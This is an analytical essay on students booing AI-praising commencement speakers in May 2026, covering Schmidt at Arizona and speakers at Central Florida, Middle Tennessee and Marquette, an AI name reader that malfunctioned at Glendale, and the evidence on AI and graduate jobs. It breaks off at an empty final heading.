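# How commentators read the May 2026 graduation boos against AI

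## The booed speeches and the people who commented on them

In May 2026, graduating students at several American universities and colleges booed when someone on stage mentioned artificial intelligence. The best-known target was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who spoke at the University of Arizona on 15 May. Clips of the booing spread quickly online, and political and technology commentators argued about what it meant. Some saw a generation turning against AI, others saw an industry with a bad public image, and two brought up the Vietnam War.

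A commencement speech is the address an invited guest gives at a graduation ceremony, which Americans call "commencement". The speaker usually congratulates the graduates and offers advice. The guests in May 2026 mostly just said "AI", but most of their listeners knew AI as generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images, code or sound on request. NPR pointed out in *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) that many of this year's undergraduates were just starting college when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Students who took the usual four years therefore had access to it for almost their whole degree.

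Most of these graduates belong to Gen Z, the people born from about 1997 to 2012, though pollsters use slightly different ranges. *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*, an Associated Press round-up, reports that the Gallup survey of Gen Z that several reporters cited after the speeches covered ages 14 to 29 (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026). "AI backlash" means public hostility to AI, whether expressed through opinions, refusal to use the technology or political action. Journalists were using the phrase before Schmidt went on stage. The Atlantic published *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* on 13 May 2026.

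### Gloria Caulfield in Orlando, 8 May

The University of Central Florida has so many graduates that it holds several ceremonies in its basketball arena, divided by college. The ceremony on the evening of Friday 8 May was for the College of Arts and Humanities and the Nicholson School of Communication and Media. One of the speakers was Gloria Caulfield, vice president of strategic alliances at the Tavistock Development Company, a real estate firm that is building the Lake Nona community in Orlando.

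Mediaite's *College Graduation Speaker Shocked When Students Loudly Boo Her* has the fullest quotations from what followed. Caulfield called change "very exciting" and also daunting. The crowd started booing when she said, "The rise of artificial intelligence is the next Industrial Revolution." The boos grew louder as she turned to the people behind her and asked, "What happened?" Somebody yelled, "AI sucks!"

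"Okay, I struck a chord," Caulfield said. "May I finish?" She then said that only a few years ago AI "was not a factor in our lives", and the graduates cheered and applauded, though she had evidently meant the line to set up a contrast. She called it a "bipolar topic", finished the contrast by saying that AI capabilities are now in the palm of our hands, and got more boos. "Passion, let's go," she said, and returned to her prepared remarks.

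### Scott Borchetta in Murfreesboro, 9 May

The next afternoon Scott Borchetta spoke at Middle Tennessee State University. He founded and runs Big Machine Records, which released Taylor Swift's first albums, and he fell out with Swift over who should own the recordings. He had a closer connection to his audience than Caulfield had to hers. The university had named its College of Media and Entertainment after him at the start of the academic year, so some of the graduates were about to receive degrees with his name on them.

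Borchetta's theme was that the music business keeps changing and people in it have to keep up. He said streaming had rewritten the economics and social media had rewritten how listeners discover music. His next sentence was "AI is rewriting production as we sit here", and the boos started then, according to the Texas radio station 92.9 NiN.

Reporters quoted different parts of Borchetta's answer. Hollingsworth and Gecker quote him as saying, "I know it. Deal with it." NPR reports that he added, "Like I said, it's a tool", and then, as the noise went on, "Then do something about it." The student newspaper, MTSU Sidelines, printed a sharper line, "Hear me now or pay me later." These quotes are compatible, and he may well have said all of them.

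"Like I said" means Borchetta had called AI a tool before the booing began. The university's own write-up, MTSU News' *MTSU spring ’26 grads urged to ‘give something back … embrace opportunities’* (2026), leaves out the boos but quotes a passage in which he compared an unused tool to a fine instrument still in its case and said that most of his artists over thirty were "deathly afraid" of AI. He also reassured the graduates that "your taste cannot be automated" and that great storytelling would remain the most valuable thing they could make.

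Hardly anyone outside Tennessee noticed Borchetta's speech at the time. Gizmodo reported that the clip surfaced only after the Arizona speech, and that Borchetta had spoken before Caulfield's video went viral. The Tennessee graduates were therefore probably not copying the ones in Florida. The late discovery also led to confusion about the order of the speeches. SiliconANGLE's *Eric Schmidt booed during commencement speech over AI remarks* (2026) put the Tennessee speech a few days before the Florida one, but it came a day after.

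### The name reader at Glendale, 15 May

The third incident involved an AI system that announced graduates, not a speech about AI. Glendale Community College, just outside Phoenix, used the system at a ceremony on the afternoon of Friday 15 May. Each student scanned a card, and the system was supposed to read out the matching name. Soon the names on the screen and over the loudspeakers no longer matched the people crossing the stage, and the system skipped some students.

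The ceremony stopped nearly an hour in. Six minutes later, Phoenix New Times reported, the college's president, Tiffany Hernandez, came to the podium and explained, "We're using a new AI system as our reader." The students booed. "That is a lesson learned for us," Hernandez said. She told the graduates that they had at least walked the stage and had a picture taken, which she hoped would be the most meaningful part, and that those whose names the system had missed could not walk a second time. They booed again. Hernandez apologized, and a few minutes later the college let students who wanted to hear their names walk again, with a person reading them.

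Phoenix New Times reported dozens of missed names, while other accounts put the number in the hundreds. The college district apologized for the disruption but declined to name the vendor, so it is hard to know what kind of AI this was. The trigger for the boos was different from the one in Florida or Tennessee. Hernandez was explaining a malfunction, and the people booing had just missed their moment on stage because of it.

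### Eric Schmidt in Tucson, 15 May

That same evening, about a hundred miles to the southeast, Schmidt addressed the University of Arizona's graduates in the football stadium. The university gave him an honorary doctorate at the ceremony. Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which funds research. His family office, Hillspire, has reportedly invested in more than a dozen AI start-ups, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

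Before Schmidt mentioned AI that night, the university's president, Suresh Garimella (2026), had described it in *President's 2026 Commencement Welcome* as a useful tool that also "introduces questions about what's real and what isn't". The university published a text of Schmidt's speech on the same page as that welcome, so readers can follow his argument in order. PC Gamer's *'I understand that fear'* (2026) is the best guide to the crowd's reactions, and goes through the speech almost line by line.

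The booing began before Schmidt reached the lectern. Some of those present had planned to boo him over allegations of sexual assault, which he denies. He opened with 1982, the year he finished his doctorate and *Time* magazine named the personal computer its Person of the Year. He said his generation of engineers had expected to make the world wiser and kinder, but it had turned out "more complicated than we had anticipated". The platforms that gave everyone a voice, he said, had also "degraded the public square". In the middle of that sentence, before he had mentioned AI, he added "like you're using now", which reads like a reply to noise from the stands.

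Schmidt said that *Time*'s Person of the Year for 2025 was the architects of artificial intelligence, and a large part of the crowd jeered. He called AI a larger and faster transformation than the last one, saying, "It will touch every profession, every classroom, every hospital." The crowd booed again, and Schmidt said, "I can hear you."

Short retellings tend to omit what he said next. Schmidt described at some length the graduates' fears that the machines were coming and the jobs "evaporating", that the climate was breaking and politics had fractured, and that they were inheriting a mess they had not made. "I understand that fear," he said. "It's rational." He said all of this before asking anything of the graduates or listing any benefits of AI. He did qualify it in his next sentence, blaming social media algorithms for amplifying the fear because fear earns clicks.

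Schmidt began urging the graduates to act only at this point. He argued that talking as if the future were already settled meant surrendering one's agency. AI was going to shape the world regardless, he said, and "the question is whether you will help shape artificial intelligence." The boos got louder. He asked the graduates to be in the room where people make the decisions, and to bring their values with them. He then made the case for optimism, citing new antibiotics and cancer treatments, materials for clean energy, and a personal tutor in any language. According to PC Gamer, the loudest booing of the night came here, when Schmidt told those who did not care about science that AI was "going to touch everything else as well".

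Schmidt answered the crowd directly at least once more. NTD's *Former Google CEO Gets Booed at Graduation Ceremony Over Remarks About AI* (2026) quotes him pleading, "If you'd let me make this point, please", about listening to a range of perspectives, including those of immigrants. The plea is missing from the university's text, so the text is not quite verbatim. But the text is more reliable on another detail. NTD reported that Schmidt urged students to "find a way to say yes" to artificial intelligence, while in the published version the phrase is part of general career advice about saying yes to an invitation, a new city or a hard project. Just before that advice, he promoted AI by comparing it to a rocket ship and telling the graduates to get on without asking which seat. He finished by saying that the future was "not yet finished" and that it was their turn to shape it.

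The speech took place on Friday, 15 May (University of Arizona, *Thousands celebrate the newest graduating class at U of A's 162nd Commencement*, 2026), though SiliconANGLE placed it on a Sunday and others wrote loosely of "the weekend". Reports also differ on the size of the class. NTD wrote of approximately 9,000 students, and Hollingsworth and Gecker of about 10,000. The university's figure of about 10,000 is the one to use, though it is the number of degrees conferred, not of students who attended. The university says its commencement draws more than 30,000 guests a year. Nobody counted how many people booed, in Tucson or anywhere else, so reporters who wrote that "thousands" did were describing how it sounded.

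Most of the coverage dwelt on these four incidents, but there were others. Hollingsworth and Gecker reported that students at Marquette University in Milwaukee petitioned against having Chris Duffey, who promotes AI for the software company Adobe, as their speaker. Duffey spoke anyway, telling them that innovation shows what people can do and that "only you can decide what should be done." One graduate said that she and others around her booed.

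### The commentators

Four commentators took the booing, or the mood behind it, as evidence of something larger.

Michelle Goldberg is an opinion columnist at the *New York Times* who writes mainly about politics. Her column appeared on 18 May, three days after Schmidt's speech. It ran under two headlines, *Why College Grads Are Booing Their Commencement Speakers* (Goldberg, 2026) and *The generation that grew up with AI hates it*. The second is close to her main claim, that the generation most exposed to AI likes it least.

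Alex Kantrowitz, a former BuzzFeed News reporter, founded Big Technology, a newsletter and podcast about the technology industry, in 2020. Many of its readers work in that industry. Big Technology published the claim that AI has a public relations emergency.

Jason Calacanis was an early investor in Uber and is a host of *All-In*, a podcast on which four investors discuss technology, markets and politics. He compared generative AI to the Vietnam War, which American students protested on their campuses in the 1960s and early 1970s. The comparison was surprising from someone who makes his living backing technology companies.

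Gary Marcus also likened generative AI to Vietnam, which was less surprising coming from him. He is a cognitive scientist, an emeritus professor at New York University and probably the most persistent critic of generative AI in public life. He has argued for years that the language models behind products like ChatGPT are unreliable and that their makers oversell them.

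## What the graduates were objecting to

All four commentators assumed that the graduates were booing artificial intelligence. This is hard to dispute for Orlando, since Caulfield's audience even cheered her mention of life before AI. It is much less clear for Tucson, because some of the crowd had planned to boo Schmidt whatever he talked about. The students who did object to AI did so for quite different reasons, and some of their complaints were really about their universities.

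### What students told reporters

The interviews are weak evidence, but they are the only direct evidence of why students booed. Reporters quoted at most a few dozen of the tens of thousands of students who attended these ceremonies, and only a handful of those quoted said they had booed.

Graduates mentioned jobs most often. Madison Fuentes, who had just graduated from Central Florida in creative writing, said in News 6's *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI?* (2026) that her classmates accept that AI exists, but "it's taking away job opportunities from us." Ethan Lubin, a media production graduate who booed and was looking for work as a video editor, told the New York Times that companies were using the technology "to replace artists rather than work alongside them". The article also ran in The Star as *Graduates boo commencement speech about AI* (2026). Kareen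 Gill, a recent graduate of American University in Washington, told NPR that she already saw fewer internships and fewer entry-level jobs such as answering phones. Modar Kajo, a film graduate, was more optimistic. He thought it might be naive to call any job AI-proof, but said he was "still quite happy" about his chances "for the foreseeable future."

A second complaint was that universities punish students for using AI and then put someone on stage to celebrate it. Olivia Malone, an Arizona graduate who is going on to law school, told Hollingsworth and Gecker that students at the university are "discouraged from using it and penalized for using it", so having "the champion of AI" as speaker made no sense to her. Sami Wargo, the Marquette graduate who booed Duffey, had applied for about 30 jobs without getting one. Many of the ads asked applicants to "collaborate with AI", but she didn't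 know what that meant, and most of her classes had banned AI.

Marquette had no university-wide AI policy. Kokal (2026), in *Marquette students are criticizing its choice for a graduation speaker*, interviewed Elena Metinidis, a reporter on the student newspaper, who described having to remember which professors forbade AI, which allowed it with conditions and which didn't mind. At Central Florida, Emkay Manfull, a first-year graphic design student who has sworn off AI, said that teachers and visiting speakers had spent the whole year telling students to use it or fall behind. A class there called "Art of AI" had caused a row in April, when students worried that they were learning to operate the software at the expense of artistic skill.

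A person can share this complaint without disliking AI. Kian Howe, a Marquette senior, called AI "a wonderful tool that's going to help the world" in Marquette Wire's *A ‘slap in the face’* (2026), but argued that universities should keep it out because it makes the school itself worth less. A survey would presumably record Howe as an optimist about AI, yet he sided with the people objecting to the speaker.

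Some also felt that the speeches were advertising. Malone called Schmidt's "the longest Gemini ad ever", referring to Google's AI model. In Orlando, Alexander Rose Tyson, an animation graduate, said that the audience began booing only when Caulfield started "glazing" AI, or praising it to excess. Caulfield had already put off some of the audience by admiring rich executives, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Max Pascual, who received a fine arts degree that day, said that praising Walt Disney instead would have been generic but would at least have shown that she knew she was talking to artists.

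Pascual also wrote to the Times that the people who push generative AI do not understand that artists enjoy the work itself, with all its small deliberate decisions. This objection is separate from worries about jobs, though people often group the two. An animator with a secure, well-paid job supervising an image generator could still make it. Neither retraining nor Borchetta's advice to treat AI as a tool would address it.

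Some interviewees also objected to AI's environmental harm, but most of them weren't at the Florida and Arizona ceremonies. Maggie Simmons, who told NPR that AI was hurting the planet and harming Black and minority communities, was still waiting to graduate from the University of Denver. Gill, who complained that AI was enriching billionaires and depleting the environment, had studied in Washington. Manfull, who gave ethical and environmental reasons for avoiding AI, was a freshman. Their views may well be common among students, but they are weak evidence of what the crowds at those ceremonies were objecting to.

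Some students did not want to hear about AI that day. Wargo said the reminder of so much uncertainty put a "little dent in what was supposed to be a celebratory day." Kiley Brockway, another Marquette senior, was tired of hearing about AI "over and over again." *Dear Commencement Speakers Stop Talking About Generative AI* (2026), a student column in The Seattle Spectator, asked speakers for hope and said graduates do not want to hear that they chose the "wrong" degree.

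In *The changing narrative of higher education in an AI era*, Kevin Brown (2026), the president of Asbury University in Kentucky, argues that the hostility may have less to do with AI's threat to jobs than with how colleges have sold themselves, as an investment that pays off in higher wages. Graduates who enrolled on that promise then heard from the stage that it had changed. "Who wouldn't boo?" he asks. This explains well why the fear about jobs hurt so much, but it still depends on that fear. If AI posed no threat to graduates' wages, the investment would still look sound and the graduates he describes would have nothing to boo. His explanation also fits the fine arts students badly, since few people choose animation for the financial return.

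### The other case against Schmidt

Student groups at Arizona had been campaigning against Schmidt for more than two weeks before he spoke. In November 2025 Michelle Ritter, his former girlfriend and business partner, sued him, alleging sexual assault and harassment. His lawyer, Patricia Glaser, calls the claims "false and defamatory". In March a Los Angeles judge sent the case to arbitration. On 28 April the university's Women and Gender Student Council sent out a petition to remove him as speaker. It had 850 signatures by early May, according to the Arizona Daily Star, and more than 1,260 two days before the ceremony. The groups also planned to hand out flyers about the allegations and, according to the Star, asked people in the stadium to turn their backs "and/or boo" when Schmidt came on.

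The petition also mentioned that Schmidt's name appears in the Epstein files, the investigative records on the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Malone said people sitting near her yelled "Epstein files!" during the speech. Being named in the files does not imply wrongdoing. National news outlets found that the files show little or no direct contact between the two men, and a spokesman for Schmidt said in The Denver Gazette's *Graduates are booing pep talks on AI at college commencements* that Schmidt had declined a meeting with Epstein and had "nothing to do with him."

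Axios' *Grads boo AI at commencement ceremonies* (2026) reports that the boos in Tucson started the moment Schmidt took the stage and grew each time he mentioned AI. The first boos were therefore not a response to anything he said about AI. Their growth is the best reason to think that AI mattered in Tucson too, but it isn't conclusive. The lines about AI were also the big lines of the speech, and a crowd that already disliked the speaker would probably have booed them anyway.

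Some people also held both grievances. Audrey Zelinka, who spoke for Students for Socialism at a press conference against Schmidt, said that her side already disagreed with Google's AI policies and its work for the American military, and learned of the lawsuit afterwards. Malone objected to the advertising and reported the Epstein shouts in the same interview. The allegations probably explain why the booing started, and AI probably explains much of why it grew. Nobody can say how much each contributed, so the commentators' best-known example is also their least clear one.

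Marquette is a clearer example, though far fewer people saw it. The university announced Duffey in February, and students objected within days, almost three months before he spoke. Metinidis told Kokal that students didn't know who he was before the announcement. Four of the eight she interviewed independently called the choice "a slap in the face". They objected to Marquette giving the platform to someone from the AI industry and had nothing against Duffey personally.

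### Ceremonies that went differently

The New York Post counted at least 25 ceremonies at which AI came up. The well-documented boos come from five places: Orlando, Murfreesboro, Glendale, Tucson and Milwaukee. Reporters surely missed some, as they nearly missed the boos for Borchetta. But even if they missed as many as they found, most of those 25 audiences let the subject pass or applauded. Anyone who followed the story through viral clips could have concluded that graduates booed AI wherever it came up.

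Some speakers got applause by taking the graduates' side against AI. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak spoke at Grand Valley State University in Michigan on 1 May, a week before Caulfield. According to Nautilus' *Finally a Commencement Speech That Gets AI Right* (2026), he told the graduates that they all had AI, meaning "actual intelligence", and they cheered. The Seattle Spectator column recounts with approval how the fashion designer Jeremy Scott ripped up his paper at the Kansas City Art Institute and said that AI "can't have an original idea".

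The comedian Ronny Chieng went furthest. He told Harvard's seniors that "the mission of your generation is to destroy AI", and General (2026), in *Ronny Chieng says what everyone’s thinking about AI at Harvard*, reports loud applause. The applause is not good evidence that the audience wanted to abolish AI, because Chieng was doing comedy, and Harvard Gazette's *Funny but serious, Chieng issues an AI warning to grads* (2026) also quotes him exempting anyone who uses AI for breakthroughs in medicine and physics. He objected to people letting a chatbot read their email and to losing the pleasure of making things. "Creating is the fun part," he said, which is close to what Pascual had written to the Times. The setting also helped him, because Harvard's graduating class invites its own Class Day speaker, whereas at Marquette the trustees had the final say after a committee with two student members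 had reviewed the nominations.

Jensen Huang's speech at Carnegie Mellon University is harder to explain, because he praised AI and apparently wasn't booed. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI systems run on. A short item by techyes, *Commencement x AI, Carnegie Mellon edition* (2026), describes a speech of nearly 20 minutes about AI and robotics and "a few ovations", but doesn't mention boos. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) doesn't mention any either, but that is weak evidence, since Middle Tennessee's official write-up left out the boos for Borchetta.

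If the reports are right, the message alone can't explain the booing. Huang told graduates at Carnegie Mellon that this was their moment "to help shape what comes next." When Schmidt asked graduates at Arizona to help shape artificial intelligence, the boos got louder. The obvious difference is the audience. Carnegie Mellon is a leading American university for computer science and robotics, and many of its graduates could expect to build these systems or work for the companies that do. Caulfield was talking to film-makers and animators. But Arizona's ceremony was for the whole university, including engineers, and the speaker's reputation may have mattered more there. With so few cases, and with audience, speaker and message all varying at once, nobody can say which of them caused the booing.

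### Pichai and Khosla at Stanford

By June at least one speaker had decided to avoid the subject. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, spoke at Stanford on 14 June. He joked that everyone had given him the same advice about what not to say, and he never named AI, but a group of graduates still walked out.

The walkout was a protest against Google's government contracts. Students for Justice in Palestine organized it with No Tech for Apartheid, and their main complaint was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI software to the Israeli government. Student groups also cited Google's reported contracts with American immigration authorities. *Silicon Valley legend Vinod Khosla tears into ‘idiotic, shortsighted, and very selfish’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that between 100 and 200 of the nearly 3,600 graduates left, or at most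 about one in eighteen, while the organizers claimed hundreds.

AI was part of the grievance, since Nimbus includes AI tools and the organizers scoffed in their statement at talk of "rapidly expanding AI". But Bove (2026), in *Hundreds of Stanford students walked out of their grad ceremony*, notes that activists had staged walkouts of similar size at Stanford's 2024 and 2025 commencements, also in support of Palestinians. The 2026 walkout is therefore poor evidence of a new mood about AI.

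Vinod Khosla still took the booing as a rejection of AI. Khosla is a venture capitalist who co-founded Sun Microsystems and whose firm invested early in OpenAI. On X he called the students "biased, idiotic, shortsighted, and very selfish". He argued that AI is the greatest opportunity for equality in history, that the poorest three billion people stand to gain from it, and that the students were putting their own interests first.

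Khosla's argument would at least have been relevant to a worried graduate in Orlando. Someone who opposes AI to protect a career in video editing does owe an answer to people who might get a doctor or a tutor from it. (Khosla has also predicted that AI could automate up to 80 percent of jobs by 2030, so he can hardly think the career worry is baseless.) But his argument doesn't address the Stanford students' objection. They were protesting on behalf of people in Gaza and the West Bank, which may have been right or wrong but wasn't self-interested, and someone could agree entirely with Khosla about AI and medicine while opposing its sale to a particular army.

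### Was AI taking the jobs?

Graduates had good reason to worry about finding work. Hollingsworth and Gecker report that unemployment among college graduates aged 22 to 27 was at its highest in a dozen years, though this is true only if we exclude the pandemic, when the rate was far higher. News 6 cites a survey of 1,000 recent graduates by the education company Cengage, in which 30 percent had found full-time jobs in 2025, down from 41 percent in 2024. The Marquette Wire reports that US entry-level job postings had fallen 35 percent since January 2023.

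These figures show that the job market was bad, but not why. Employers were still advertising far more jobs at the start of 2023 than before the pandemic, so almost any later count looks low by comparison. Interest rates had also risen steeply, and technology companies were cutting staff they had hired in the boom. Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures show that recent graduates had lost their usual advantage over the average worker by about 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

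Economists try to isolate the effect of AI by comparing "exposed" occupations, whose tasks a language model could do or greatly speed up, with occupations where it would be little help. The result that best supports the graduates comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and controlled for changes affecting each firm as a whole, so that company-wide job cuts would not be counted as an AI effect. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

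The age pattern is the persuasive part, because a general slump in software, for example, should hurt programmers of every age. Critics usually reply that firms under pressure stop hiring before they start firing, so young workers suffer first in any slump, with or without AI. They also note that the decline began when few employers were making serious use of language models. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors partly answered the critics by excluding technology firms and computer occupations, and the pattern held.

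In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard used résumé and job-posting data on about 285,000 American firms to identify those that had advertised for people to build generative AI into the business. From early 2023, junior employment at those firms fell relative to the others, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, while senior employment kept growing. The weakness is that firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that had already decided to employ fewer juniors might be keener to try it, which would produce much the same data.

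Other economists found almost no effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had made no significant difference to either, and the estimates ruled out average effects of more than about 1 percent. In the United States, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing, and in October 2025 reported no discernible disruption 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix was shifting only a little faster than in the early years of the internet.

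These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Danish study mostly concerns people who already had jobs, so it would largely miss graduates who were never hired. The Yale measure covers the whole workforce, in which 22-year-olds in exposed occupations are a tiny fraction. *Labor market impacts of AI*, published in March 2026 by the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, found both results in one set of American survey data. Unemployment had not risen systematically among workers in exposed occupations, but young people were starting jobs in those occupations at a rate about 14 percent lower than in 2022. That drop only just reached statistical significance and did not appear among workers over 25. Anthropic sells AI, though that interest might be expected to push its economists towards finding no effect.

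If AI has affected the labour market so far, it has probably affected people of about the graduates' age, through jobs that employers never filled. How much of the bad job market AI explains is still disputed, and all of these data predate the class of 2026. The clearest declines are in software development and customer service, while most of Caulfield's audience was heading into film, animation, writing and similar fields, where the evidence is much thinner. The data therefore give more support to Gigi Martin, a computer science senior at Marquette who called the choice of Duffey tone-deaf, than to the graduates who booed in Orlando.

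## Goldberg's argument that the boos were a political refusal

In her column of 18 May, Goldberg argues that by booing, the graduates rejected a bargain that the AI industry had offered young Americans, who had no part in writing it. Neither of the column's headlines conveys this argument, and most of the column is about Americans of all ages and their government.

Goldberg argues that the Arizona graduates were refusing AI when they booed Schmidt's advice to "find a way to say yes". She says the people most exposed to AI like it least, citing a Times poll in which voters under 30 were the most likely to call it "mostly bad". In her account, Americans are more hostile to AI than people elsewhere, partly because they know their government is too "sclerotic" to handle it. She argues that other countries have unions and public programmes that give workers a share of what a new technology brings,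 while the United States has been dismantling its labour movement since Reagan. She adds that the industry spends heavily on elections and tells everyone to adopt AI on its terms or be left behind.

She adds grievances unrelated to work. Grocery stores use shoppers' personal data to set prices, health insurers use AI to decide which treatments to cover, and a Medicare pilot programme has left some patients waiting weeks longer for procedures. Retired people could share all of these complaints, which is another sign that Goldberg is explaining a national mood more than a generational one.

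### Trust in government

Goldberg's evidence on trust comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The report includes a survey by the polling company Ipsos, which asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025 whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Only 31 percent of Americans did, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54 percent, and Singapore had the highest share, at 81 percent.

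Goldberg reports the ranking correctly, but the country just above the United States is Japan, her first example of a country that handles AI better. Japan scored 32 percent, and Ipsos questioned fewer than 800 people per country on average, so the one-point gap between the two countries is too small to be meaningful. Sweden, the only Nordic country in the survey, scored 46 percent, also below average. If good institutions produced trust in AI regulation, both Japan and Sweden should have scored much higher.

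The American figure also depends on the question. In a Pew survey the same spring, 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. The answers also differed by party. The Next Web reports that in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. Some of this distrust is probably partisan, since a belief that government is too slow and rigid to act shouldn't depend much on who is president.

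### Japan, the Nordic countries and the missing unions

Goldberg relies on Bharat Ramamurti, a former deputy director of President Biden's National Economic Council, for the comparison with other countries. Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* describes several foreign models. In Japan, ministries publish guidelines that encourage firms to use AI alongside workers, and subsidies for automation often require a firm to retrain or keep its staff. In the Nordic countries, industry-wide agreements often require employers to consult workers before introducing AI, and unions can trade their consent for training, wage protection or help moving to another job. Singapore gives every adult credits to spend on courses.

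Only 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, so few can bargain like this. Ramamurti's main exception is the Writers Guild of America, whose members went on strike in 2023 and won rules that stop studios from requiring writers to use AI or from using it to generate original content in their place. Goldberg thinks Americans lack this kind of say. Many of the graduates in Orlando were heading for the same industry.

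Ramamurti also calls American government "sclerotic", and Goldberg may have taken the word from him. Ramamurti, a former official, uses it to criticize politicians who act only once a problem has become a crisis. Goldberg says that Americans in general "know" their government is sclerotic, but neither Ramamurti's article nor the Ipsos survey establishes that.

Ramamurti describes policies but says much less about whether they work. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, takes a less favorable view of Japan in *Maximising the benefits of AI*. It concludes that Japan appears to trail other countries in training workers to use AI and consulting them about it, with older and non-regular employees most likely to miss out. Yet according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and the labour market in Japan*, workers there tend to be very positive about AI's effect on their performance,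 conditions and wages, and those who use it are more likely to expect it to create jobs than to destroy them.

The Japanese seem fairly relaxed about AI and work, even though they don't much trust their government to regulate it and their employers seldom consult them. A simpler explanation is that Japan is short of workers. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang (2026), in *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society*, argue that East Asian policymakers with ageing populations and shrinking workforces see AI as a way to fill labour gaps. People in a country short of workers have less to fear from a machine that does their work, whatever their unions are like.

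The Nordic example is better because bargaining there does give workers a say. Goldberg cites these countries' continued adoption of technology, such as Norway's new self-driving buses, as evidence that the bargaining succeeds. But unions can agree to a technology without the public liking it.

### AI-linked layoffs

Goldberg's figure of almost 120,000 AI-linked job losses comes from the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that has fought federal attempts to block state AI laws. According to the encyclopedia entry *Alliance for Secure AI*, the group's website JobLoss.ai counts eliminated jobs where AI was a cited factor.

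Other tallies are about as high as the one Goldberg chose. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the layoffs American employers announce and their stated reasons. Employers blamed AI for 6,280 cuts in November 2025, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025). In May 2026 they blamed it for 38,579, more than for any other reason, according to CME Group (2026). The Center for AI Safety, in *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, cites a Challenger total of more than 100,000 for the first half of 2026.

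All of these numbers depend on what employers say, and employers have a motive to blame AI because it sounds better to investors than admitting that the company hired too many people. California has tried to measure the effect without asking employers, by linking unemployment insurance claims to how exposed each occupation is to AI. UCLA's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026) reports no statewide surge in layoffs among highly exposed workers as of May 2026, though there were early signs of disruption. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so 120,000 over a year or more is a small fraction.

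This does limited damage to Goldberg's argument, because she mainly needs Americans to feel insecure, and companies that announce they are replacing people with AI will make them feel insecure whether or not it's true. A bigger problem for her is in Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on a 2026 survey of 32 countries. Americans were the likeliest of all to think that AI would make their country's economy worse, but American workers were less likely than workers elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally. They were worried about the country more than about their own jobs. That looks more like a political judgement than like personal insecurity, so it fits her conclusion better than it fits the route she takes to it. (Graduates without a job may of course feel differently from people who have one.)

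### Political money

AI companies and investors are spending a lot on the 2026 elections. The largest AI group is Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants lighter regulation. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The group's main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president. With its affiliates, it had raised more than $140 million by mid-April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

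Goldberg quotes Politico on groups supporting "AI and crypto", a pairing that makes AI look like a bigger spender than it is. The Nation (2026) counted more than $321 million for super PACs funded by the two industries together, but crypto spends more than AI. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* attributes $189 million of this year's corporate election money to crypto businesses, more than a third of the total.

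The AI companies also disagree with each other. The Texas Tribune reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours stronger safeguards. Public First Action backed Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wanted to regulate AI and ran for Congress, while Leading the Future opposed him. He lost the Democratic primary in June, and said in a concession speech quoted by WYSU (2026) that "AI oligarchs" had learned "just how ready people are to push back." An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office reports that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and that Bores was the only Public First Action candidate who had lost. Neither record shows much about a group's influence, because groups that want influence also back candidates who are going to win anyway.

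Goldberg goes further and says that the industry's attempts "to game the democratic system" are a big part of why people dislike it. But Americans were already wary of AI before Leading the Future began in August 2025. Asia Times' *I love AI and why you should too* (2025) cites a 2024 Ipsos poll in which no country was both more nervous about AI and less excited about it than the United States. The campaign money may have increased the dislike, but it can't have started it.

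Goldberg has better evidence that the industry's message is "coercive," some of it from campus. Emkay Manfull, the Central Florida student who has sworn off AI, had spent a year hearing that she should use it or fall behind. Borchetta told his audience to deal with it. Goldberg argues that technology billionaires would hardly predict mass unemployment if they feared voters, and she takes this as proof that America's "democratic feedback loop" is broken.

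Georgetown Law's *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* makes nearly the opposite claim, that American legislators do respond to public worries about AI. One example is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which made it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. But the industry largely supported that law, so its passage is weak evidence for the claim. Colorado passed a law to protect people from AI systems that help decide on jobs, housing or loans, but businesses objected, Ramamurti writes, and a court blocked it before it took effect. Goldberg doesn't mention the Colorado law, though it would have supported her argument.

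### Do weak institutions explain the hostility?

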